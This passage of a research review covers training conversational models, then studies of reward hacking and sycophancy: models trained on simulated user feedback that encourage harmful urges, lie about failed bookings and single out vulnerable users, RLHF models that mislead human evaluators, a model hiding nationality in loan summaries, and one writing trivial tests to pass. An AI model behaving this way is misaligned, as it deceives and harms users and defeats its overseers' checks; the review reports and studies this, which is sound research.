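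Another problem arises when users respond differently to the same approach. In the invented tutoring example, explaining brackets scores 9 with 60% of students and 2 with the rest, while asking to see their working always scores 8. Suppose the reference tutor does each half the time, the scores are divided by 10, and β is 0.1. KL-penalised reinforcement learning averages over students before taking the exponential, so the optimal tutor asks 86% of the time. DRIFT takes the exponential of each conversation's score first, so its tutor asks only 38% of the time. DRIFT gives high weights to explanations that happened to suit the student, but the tutor can't choose its students. Refit avoids this bias because its weights are proportional to the scores, but it raises the share of asking only from 50% to 56%.

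### How well weighted imitation works

Mu and colleagues avoided the problem of lucky users because their "user" was a fixed message. The model had up to five attempts at a mathematics problem, and after a wrong answer it received the reply "Incorrect. Please think again." A correct answer scored 1 on the first attempt and 10% less with each further attempt, minus a penalty for repeating answers.

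The unweighted baseline used the same conversations with every weight set to 1. The filtered baseline, based on an earlier method called STaR, kept only conversations in which the second attempt was correct. UFO is a reinforcement-learning method that generates new conversations throughout training. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within five attempts, averaged over three mathematics tests and three general multiple-choice tests.

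| Training | Qwen2.5 3B, mathematics | Qwen2.5 3B, general | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 57.9 | 32.3 | 63.8 |
| Unweighted imitation | 46.7 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 63.8 |
| Filtered imitation, two attempts | 43.4 | 66.7 | 37.0 | 68.0 |
| DRIFT | 49.5 | 71.5 | 41.2 | 70.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (UFO) | 48.5 | 71.8 | 39.9 | 72.3 |

DRIFT did about as well as reinforcement learning. Its training time stayed close to that of supervised fine-tuning as the number of attempts grew, while UFO's rose much faster. The cleanest test of the weights is the comparison with unweighted imitation, which DRIFT beat by 3 to 5 points in mathematics.

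The general tests are harder to interpret. GPQA, one of these tests, has four options per question, so a model with five attempts would score 100% by guessing if it never repeated an option. The 3B model's GPQA score rose from 47.9% to 72.7%, perhaps mostly because it stopped repeating answers. Mu and colleagues found that UFO guessed by elimination, and one of their examples shows DRIFT reaching a right answer through wrong chemistry.

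DRIFT also departs from its own theorem by training only on the last reply of each conversation. Every earlier reply was a wrong answer, and training on them too made the model worse in a comparison on one mathematics test. A developer of an open-ended tutor has no such rule for which replies to leave out, because a successful lesson can contain good and bad replies in any order.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested three-step conversations in which a scripted teacher asked for a solution, encouraged more thought and then asked for a final answer. GPT-4o scored each conversation, and all the methods trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same logged conversations. These are average accuracies over the six datasets, with and without instructions to reason before replying.

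| Training | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 28.6% |
| DPO on final answers | 49.1% | 56.0% |
| Imitating the best conversations | 64.1% | 57.3% |
| Refit | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Swift | 66.2% | 65.9% |

Swift leads filtered imitation by 2 points without reasoning, which is about one standard error, so most of the improvement in that setting comes from choosing good conversations. Its lead grows to nearly 9 points with reasoning, which is too large to be chance.

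The results were much weaker when the model could ask clarifying questions. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, accuracy rose from 10% to 24% with Swift and 28% with Refit, both about the 25% expected from guessing. The overall score given by GPT-4o, which training was supposed to increase, fell slightly from 4.9 to 4.7 with Swift and 4.6 with Refit. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test the models with people.

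### Having a teacher grade the model's replies

In on-policy distillation, the learner holds a conversation, and a teacher model computes its own probabilities for every token the learner wrote, given the same transcript. The loss moves the learner's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the conversation doesn't need a score. Like DAgger, this trains the learner on histories it produced itself. *TurnOPD* (2026) describes the multi-turn version, in which an early action by the learner changes everything the teacher later evaluates.

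On-policy distillation can move the distribution shift from the learner to the teacher. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found that learners' replies became less and less probable under the teacher as a task went on, and longer training didn't solve this. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) warns that early errors lead to histories on which the teacher's guidance is less reliable. One remedy is to let the teacher take some turns early in training. *UOPD* (2026) has the teacher take over when it is uncertain about the learner's action, and reports better results than plain on-policy distillation on household, shopping and search tasks.

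Good advice may also be useless to a weak learner. For example, a teacher might prefer an explanation that leads to a proof the small model can't finish. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) therefore tries out the teacher's action and gives that turn more weight in training if the learner then does better on the task.

Even strong teacher models get lost in the conversations where Laban's team revealed instructions piece by piece. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) solve this by using the same model as teacher and learner. The teacher sees all the requirements in one bulleted list, while the learner gets them over several turns.

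Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to wait or ask when information is missing. After this stage, the model keeps putting off its answer even when it has all the facts. In the second stage, the learner holds a conversation, writing all the replies before the final answer. The teacher answers the bulleted list, and the learner is trained to match the teacher's token-by-token probabilities for that answer in the conversation. The learner's earlier replies stay in the transcript, so it practises answering well after whatever it wrote before.

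The experiments tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on school word problems. Before training, the models lost at least 31% of their single-message performance in conversation. After training, they reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, and conversations used up to 33% fewer tokens.

*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the intermediate replies. For these, the teacher sees the user's messages so far but not the model's earlier replies, so the model's earlier mistakes can't influence the grading. For the final answer, the teacher also sees the complete instruction. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy in conversation from 52.8% to 66.1%, averaged over four kinds of task, and closed about half the gap to its single-message accuracy. Single-message accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points on any task.

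Neither method uses a reward during distillation, so reinforcement learning isn't necessary to fix much of the "lost in conversation" problem. But both need a complete instruction that contains everything the user will eventually mention. Developers can write one for a benchmark, but ordinary conversations rarely have one, and users may change their minds. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) extends the approach to revised requests by using a separate complete instruction for each version.

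### Learning without forgetting

Developers also care about what a model loses in training. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and measured how their accuracy changed on others. The supervised models were trained on correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The reinforcement-learning models received a reward of 1 for each correct answer they generated and 0 otherwise. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

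| Task in training | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on other tasks | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means the other tasks improved slightly. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so the penalty doesn't explain the result.

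The source of the data seems to be the main explanation for the forgetting. Supervised models trained on their own correct answers, all sampled before training began, still forgot a lot. When the team generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training matched or exceeded the original supervised models' gains with little or no forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by testing four methods on science questions. The methods differed in whether they used the model's current answers or fixed data, and in whether they learned from wrong answers. Imitating only the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh during training, preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that learned from wrong answers but used fixed data forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. In another test, a model trained by supervised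 learning on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning model matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

The two teams disagree about what causes forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that it depends on how far the model moves from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that this doesn't always hold. Their result for answers sampled before training is also hard to reconcile with the theory, since filtering those answers should give the successful distribution closest to the starting model. This may be because repeated training on a fixed sample moves the model past that distribution.

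These language tasks were all single-turn and had answers a program could check, so the results may not carry over to long conversations. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reviews later work with similar findings, including a method in which a copy of the model is given a demonstration and grades the original model's own attempts.

### What reinforcement learning can still add

Supervised methods can change all three of the things that the usual comparison bundles together.

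| Method | Whose conversations | Signal | Unit of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered imitation | The model's own, from before the update | The best replies, copied token by token | Whole conversation |
| DRIFT, Refit and Swift | The model's own, from before training | Replies copied in proportion to a weight | Whole conversation |
| On-policy distillation | The current model's own | A teacher's probabilities | Single token |

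Supervised training can therefore also benefit from on-policy data and whole-conversation feedback. Reinforcement learning still has an advantage when good conversations are rare at the start, because the model can keep searching for them as it improves. In Mu's experiments, generating new conversations halfway through DRIFT training raised the 3B model's average over all six tests from 60.5% to 61.2%. Replacing the second half of training with reinforcement learning raised it to 62.5%. Reinforcement learning alone reached 60.2% with the same number of training steps, so weighted imitation was also a useful first stage.

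These gains are small, but a model has little left to discover after five attempts at a mathematics problem. In a twenty-turn tutoring session, the original model may almost never succeed, and differences between students make some good replies look bad. Repeated sampling helps with both problems. Filtered imitation becomes a simple form of reinforcement learning when the developer generates new conversations after every update and trains the model on the successful ones. The developer must still choose how often to generate new conversations and whether to train on the failures too.

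## Experiments in which preference training goes wrong

Filtering, reward weighting and reinforcement learning all teach a model to produce more of whatever scores well. If the judge overrates some bad replies, the model learns to produce more of those too. This is called reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but the quality it was supposed to measure does not. Researchers have produced it with simulated users and with a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. They disagree about whether anyone has produced it with human evaluators.

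### How training magnifies a judge's mistakes

Suppose a student insists that the mistake is in the division, which is actually correct. The reference tutor corrects the student 80% of the time and agrees the other 20%. The reward model gives every correction a score of 1. It gives nine-tenths of the agreeing replies a score of 0, but the other tenth are so warm and encouraging that they score 3. On average, the reward model rightly favors corrections, which score 1, over agreeing replies, which average 0.3.

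KL-penalised training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(r/β) and rescales. With β = 2, the tutor agrees 17% of the time, a small improvement. It agrees 21% of the time with β = 1, 58% with β = 0.5, and 99% with β = 0.25, almost always by giving the warm reply. The average score rises each time β is lowered. Researchers call this over-optimisation, in which a little training against an imperfect score helps but more of it does harm.

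Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a formula for how much training changes it. Let p be the reference model's share of agreeing replies, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over its agreeing and correcting replies. The share of agreeing replies then changes by

p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

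where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all replies. For the tutor with β = 0.5, this is 0.16 × (41.2 − 7.4) / 14.2 = 0.38, which takes the share from 20% to 58%. When β is large, only the difference between the average scores matters. When β is small, a few replies with extreme scores can decide the result.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They added a wrong opinion from the user to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As N grew, picking the highest-scoring of N answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. Although the reward models favoured correcting answers on most questions, a version of the model trained with RLHF was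 still more sycophantic overall than the supervised version.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every reply that agrees with a false claim. A penalty of β · log(m₁/m₀) keeps agreement at the reference model's level, which is 0.86 points for the tutor with β = 0.5. The resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all policies that don't increase sycophancy. They did not train a model this way, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty worked when choosing the best of N answers. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model could also learn to exploit the detector's errors.

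### What more turns add

In a single reply, a model can exploit only the weaknesses a judge already has. Over several turns, it can also affect what the user writes next and how the user feels when rating the conversation. Its earlier replies also stay in the transcript, so a bad habit that earned a high score at turn two is part of the context at turn three.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls a reward hack multi-step if at least two of its steps are necessary and neither is enough alone. For example, a tutor might set exercises that are far too easy and then ask the student to rate their progress. An annotator who checked the replies one at a time might not object to either, because easy exercises can be good teaching and asking for a rating is harmless. Together, however, they produce a high rating for a lesson in which the student learned nothing.

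### Training on simulated users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in almost all the test situations. In each round, the model held new conversations with simulated users, who rated its messages from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The KTO algorithm then used these labels to update the model for the next round.

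| Setting | Assistant replies | What the simulated user liked | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | 2 | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie about it, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | 2 | Conversations after trying something risky | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | 1 | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

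The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained model praised the plan and advised her how to avoid detection. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging their harmful urges, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only some users would. The model could read notes about each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges and behaved properly with everyone else.

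Even a small minority of vulnerable users is enough for training to reward encouragement, because the model can respond to each user differently. Suppose encouragement raises the rating by 3 points with a vulnerable user and lowers it by 3 with anyone else. If the model can't tell them apart, encouraging everyone raises the average rating only when more than half the users are vulnerable, but if it can, encouraging just the vulnerable users raises the average however few they are.

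In another version, the model learned to target vulnerable users even when the only difference in the notes was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. When the researchers removed the notes and made the opening messages hard to tell apart, the model struggled to target vulnerable users in one turn but had no trouble with two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to work out the user's type from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully with 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others. This is some of the clearest evidence that an extra turn can make manipulation easier, because it lets the model find out which users are susceptible.

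As the first of two safeguards, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. But it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without the safety data, those tests had hardly detected the problem, and they detected nothing when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

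The second safeguard was an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, that removed harmful conversations from the training data. It often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The judge missed this even though it had access to the error messages and its instructions warned it about hidden errors. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model became harmful by training on the borderline ones that remained.

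These experiments show what can happen but not how often it would. The simulated booking tool always failed. In the advice setting, users who tried the risky activity always had a good experience, which made them more generous with later ratings. All the users were simulated, although OpenAI had a related problem with a GPT-4o update in 2025. The experiments also offer little support for the idea that longer conversations make manipulation worse. With conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable, and the models were not significantly more harmful than with one or two turns. Williams and colleagues suspect that their training method was too weak for the longer task.

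### A reward model for counselling

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found that a model can also exploit a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists, which is a more realistic judge than simulated users who reward theft. They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters to write a counsellor's next reply in 10,000 recorded conversations. They checked its real quality with MindEval, a test in which the model counsels 50 simulated patients for ten turns each and an AI judge rates the conversations from 1 to 6.

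The reward model's score rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", and the model had picked up many other habits, such as asking several questions in one reply and repeating at length what the patient had just said. In one conversation, a patient mentioned having ice cream with his wife after her dentist's appointment. The model mistook this for their first date, asked what she had been like, and in the same reply offered to talk about his family or anything else on his mind.

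Most of the damage was to style. Late in training, the rating for natural, unformulaic communication had fallen by 0.77 from its level at the peak, while the rating for clinical accuracy had fallen by 0.12. A well-placed question can be very useful in a long conversation, but a reward model that gives higher scores to responses with questions can also teach a model to ask three at once.

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, changes the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new penalty each time, and a smaller model then checks every reply for all the habits on the current list:

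reward = r(s, y) − 0.5 × (number of listed habits in the reply).

A penalty comes off the list once no sampled reply triggers it. The counselling run produced 20 penalties, including one for stacked questions at step 37. The team also tested the method on short stories, with a different reward model and a quality score from 0 to 100.

| Training | Counselling, peak | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, peak | Stories, step 200 |
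|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties did better on both tasks than stopping training at the peak, although they slowed the decline without quite preventing it. The model that proposed the penalties also played the patients and judged the MindEval conversations, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other judges found an advantage at least as large. Without penalties, over 90% of the final counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply showed more than four. With penalties, the average was below two.

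The multi-turn experiment is the most important one for long conversations. The counsellor wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each one with the earlier turns in view. The result was much the same as in single-turn training. MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing, although there was reason to expect less hacking, since a judge that sees three previous replies beginning with "Okay" might mark down the fourth. The run led to some of the same penalties, including those for stacked questions and for questions that make the patient choose between options. With the penalties, the MindEval score stayed high.

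Training on the model's own conversations therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking. The experiment is weaker evidence about judging whole conversations, because the reward was the average of separate scores for each reply. A judge who compared finished transcripts might notice that every reply ended with three questions, though such a judge could have other weaknesses.

The team also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected reply showed one of the penalised habits, which increased the training set by half. A counsellor trained with the new reward model went wrong in the same way, mostly with new habits, although stacked questions came back too. The old and new reward models had almost the same accuracy on test data, 78.5% and 78.6%, so accuracy on ordinary comparisons is a poor guide to how easily a reward model can be exploited.

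Dynalize can act only after a habit has become common enough to detect, and it has to check every reply. It also relies on a language model to classify habits as bad. Restating a patient's words, for example, can be good counselling, and the psychologists whose preferences trained the reward model may have liked it for that reason. No human patients or psychologists rated the final models.

### Do human evaluators fall for it?

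*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators each had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In another, ten students had ten minutes to check a computer program.

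RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were correct. The evaluators also got worse at spotting errors. On the story task, with a reward model made for it, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence from the stories and wrote programs that were harder to read.

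In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code behind these results and report serious problems. The problems weaken the evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but during training the model received fewer than 500. In 86% to 88% of cases, the part it saw didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all. The model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't reward correct answers, so training could only make the model's arguments more persuasive.

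Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the full stories, a general-purpose reward model and the newer Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. The reward hacking also disappeared when they kept Llama 3.1 but removed most of the story again, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result. They did not rerun the other story experiment, the programming task or the human study.

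Wen and colleagues defend the limited information as realistic, since human judges rarely have time to check long sources. This is true of many conversations, so the experiment may still show what happens in them. A judge who reads a tutoring transcript without the textbook can't check the tutor's quotations from it, so training would reward quotations that sound right. But the experiment doesn't show that RLHF has this effect when the model and the judge both have the facts. The clearest remedy is to give the judge the source material. In the one setting where anyone has tested this, with a newer model, training made the answers more accurate.

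### Rewarding one turn at a time

Farquhar and colleagues propose a more general way to prevent multi-step hacks. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the reward for that action plus all later rewards. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), leaves out the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval instead:

ordinary training: maximise r(now) + expected r(later),

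MONA: maximise r(now) + approval(now).

Training optimises each action only for immediate approval, but the overseer considers longer-term effects when giving it. Approval depends on how useful the overseer expects the action to be, before the outcome is known. In the invented tutoring example, an overseer who knows that students make different kinds of mistake would approve of asking to see some working. They would be less likely to approve of pointlessly easy exercises, and the tutor would gain nothing from the high rating those exercises later produced. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence future states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to make the current action look good.

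MONA was tested in three small environments where multi-step hacks can earn reward. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed those tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on proper tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs.

In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. With MONA, its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without information about nationality.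 The third environment was a simple grid in which a program could block a camera to collect a reward twice. The program did so when it optimised many steps ahead but not when it optimised only one step ahead.

MONA fails if approval depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan test, a frozen copy of a model made the decision from each summary, and approval depended on the copy's success. The hidden signals came back, because a slanted summary still led to more accurate decisions. This makes MONA hard to combine with methods that simulate the rest of a conversation to estimate a reply's value, such as REFUEL or Zhang's method for teaching clarifying questions. Farquhar and colleagues discuss an opposite proposal, in which judges see a simulated outcome so that flattery doesn't fool them. They argue that this protects against single bad replies but allows multi-step hacks.

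An AI trained with MONA doesn't learn any strategy that works for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. The MONA paper's example is a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first thought was a blunder. The teacher experiment by Shani's team suggests that this limit may also hurt performance in conversation, since training on whole conversations beat training on an AI judge's predictions about single replies, which are similar to the overseer's approval in MONA. But the judge rated how good the lessons looked, so some of the advantage of training on whole conversations could be reward hacking.

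None of these experiments involved a conversation with a user, and two of the three environments had only two steps. MONA also can't stop single-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, because agreeing with a user is rewarded immediately. The therapy and politics results in Williams's experiment involved single replies, so MONA would not have prevented them. It might have helped in the advice setting, where the reward came from what the user did next. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, whose reward hacks people can usually still find and correct.

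### Flattery without preference training

Supervised models also flatter and mislead if their training data contain flattering and misleading responses. Wen's evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers from a model that had only supervised training.

Tests of finished chat models can't show which stage of training is responsible for sycophancy. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when the user made a false claim. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), three of five models that handle images as well as text showed more sycophantic reasoning under repeated pressure than under a single message. The other two showed less, including Grok 4.2, which improved by 26 percentage points.

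These rates also depend on how the test defines sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) points out that some tests count every changed answer as a failure, even if the user was right, and that others penalise appropriate sympathy. Tests usually use short exchanges, but *SPINE* (2026) applies up to 25 turns of pressure, each written in response to the model's last reply. *FIGS* objects that few real conversations involve such relentless pressure.

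*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tests 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories to find out when sycophancy develops. In one example, a user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers insert a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", as the assistant's first answer. The user then either disagrees or sends a neutral message, and the model gives its verdict again. The researchers measure how much more often the model abandons the first verdict after disagreement than after a neutral message.

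In most of the histories, this tendency was present before post-training began. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when the developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining. In Apertus, another open model, it rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during supervised fine-tuning and was 0.30 in the final version. Across 29 histories, it typically changed by 0.11 between the start and end of post-training, rising in some and falling in others. Shapira's penalty only stops training from making models more sycophantic, so even if it worked perfectly, many models would still be sycophantic.

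Post-training had a larger effect on which questions a model gives way on. For Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, using the version saved after preference training to predict which questions the final model gives way on removed 85% of the error left after accounting for its answers without pressure. Using a model trained differently from the same starting point removed only 19%. But supervised training also shaped this pattern. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the version saved after supervised training alone removed 89% of the error, and the version saved after preference training removed 91%. Huang and Cai inserted right and wrong verdicts equally often, so they measured how readily a model gives way, including when giving way is correct.

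Ordinary supervised training tends to reproduce the flattery in its data, whereas training against a flawed score can increase it. Supervised training can also increase flattery if a flawed judge selects the examples. Williams and colleagues first ran their experiments by fine-tuning on only the highest-rated conversations, with the ordinary supervised loss. The models learned similar harmful behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably. Selection also increases agreement in the tutor with the overrated warm reply, but only when it is strong enough. Training the tutor on all its replies leaves agreement at 20%. Training it on only the highest-scored reply out of every 4 lowers agreement to 8%, while selecting one out of every 16 raises it to 28%, and one out of every 100 raises it to 87%.

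## Evidence from human users and deployed chatbots

The judges in most of these experiments were AI models or paid evaluators. People who use a deployed chatbot have their own reasons for talking to it, and they constantly react to it by thanking it, correcting it, asking for another answer or leaving. Developers have trained on these reactions since at least 2019, and several have raised engagement or approval in live tests. It is much harder to find out whether users benefited. The effects of supervised and preference-based training are also hard to separate, because a company that releases a new model usually changes the data, the rewards and the product at the same time.

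### Reactions as a training signal

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tried to learn from how people behaved in a chat, without asking them for ratings. They put more than 40 small dialogue models online and collected 14,232 pairs of a user message and a reply. Their reward combined signs of enjoyment, including positive sentiment in the user's messages, longer conversations, more words typed, and laughter, measured by counting "ha"s. The chatbot also earned points for asking questions. The researchers trained new models on the stored chats alone, then had 90 crowdworkers talk to these models for at least three turns and rate them.

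One model trained without a KL penalty learned to ask a question at every turn and to fill every reply to the maximum length, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Models trained with the penalty wrote more plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Their total scores on five qualities, each rated from 1 to 7, were 14.0 to 14.7, compared with 10.6 to 11.9 for the models without the penalty.

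Jaques and colleagues report in a footnote that their reinforcement-learning models drew more positive reactions from people than the supervised model they started from, but people did not rate their quality any higher. They attribute the lack of improvement in ratings to the rewards, which covered only part of what makes a conversation good. The models were small recurrent networks, much weaker than any current chatbot, but few later studies have tested both a supervised model and its reinforcement-learning successor with people.

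### Rewarding continued use

A companion chatbot has no task to complete, so its developers often measure success by how much people use it. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used this measure at Chai, whose app lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on novels and trained a small reward model on stored chats to predict how users would react to a reply. At each turn, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and the app sent the one with the highest predicted reward.

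Selection by reward did not change the chatbot's weights, so the live test compared the same supervised model with and without it. The team assigned separate groups of new users to each version for 30 days. Retention is the share of users still chatting on day 30, and all figures are relative to the version without selection.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
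|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, with margins of error of about 4.5 points on retention. A reply can keep someone typing, perhaps by leaving something unresolved, without making them want to return the next week. Even a developer who cares only about engagement therefore has to decide over what period to measure it, and the length of a single conversation is a poor proxy for use over a month.

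Explicit ratings were less useful. About 84% of the star ratings on Chai were the maximum of four, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no detectable effect on conversation length. One that predicted three stars or more lengthened conversations by 9.8%. Conversations also became 6% shorter when the team delayed each reply by two seconds, so a slower server could hide a real improvement in the model.

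In a service built for a specific purpose, a long conversation can be a sign of progress or of difficulty. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through practical tasks. Users who completed a task rated the assistant 4.17 out of 5 on average, while those who never started one rated it 3.05. Conversations with more turns spent on greetings and searching had slightly lower ratings. An AI tutor rewarded for long conversations could earn that reward by teaching a whole chapter or by taking twenty turns to understand the question.

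### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes training on a different signal, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. A reward model took up to ten turns of history as input and estimated how likely the next reply was to get a heart. The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the heart prediction. In a live test, users sent each version at least a million messages.

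| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise, from 1,000 to about 1,280 hearts per million replies, is too large to be chance. The smaller rise is less certain than its p-value of 0.03 suggests. Han and colleagues assigned users to versions at random but calculated the error as if every message were independent, even though one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

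Models rewarded for receiving hearts learned to end conversations, a clear case of reward hacking with real users. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The rewarded models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version with the highest reward weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn to a user whose messages were unclear.

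The heart may well have been thanks for the whole conversation, but the reward model credited it to the last reply. Scoring the complete conversation would have avoided that mistake. The test is not evidence against reinforcement learning itself, because the baseline had also been trained with it, using different rewards.

A later Meta project gave users' reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found behavioural signals too noisy to be the main reward and relied mostly on the preferences of trained annotators. Eventually, they used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or leave a thumbs-up only to choose examples for supervised training.

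Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement in seven-day live tests, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth. These results are solid evidence for the process as a whole, but they don't show how much of the 19.4% a purely supervised version would have achieved. Each cycle combined fresh conversations, new reward models, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and the team was also adding features such as image generation.

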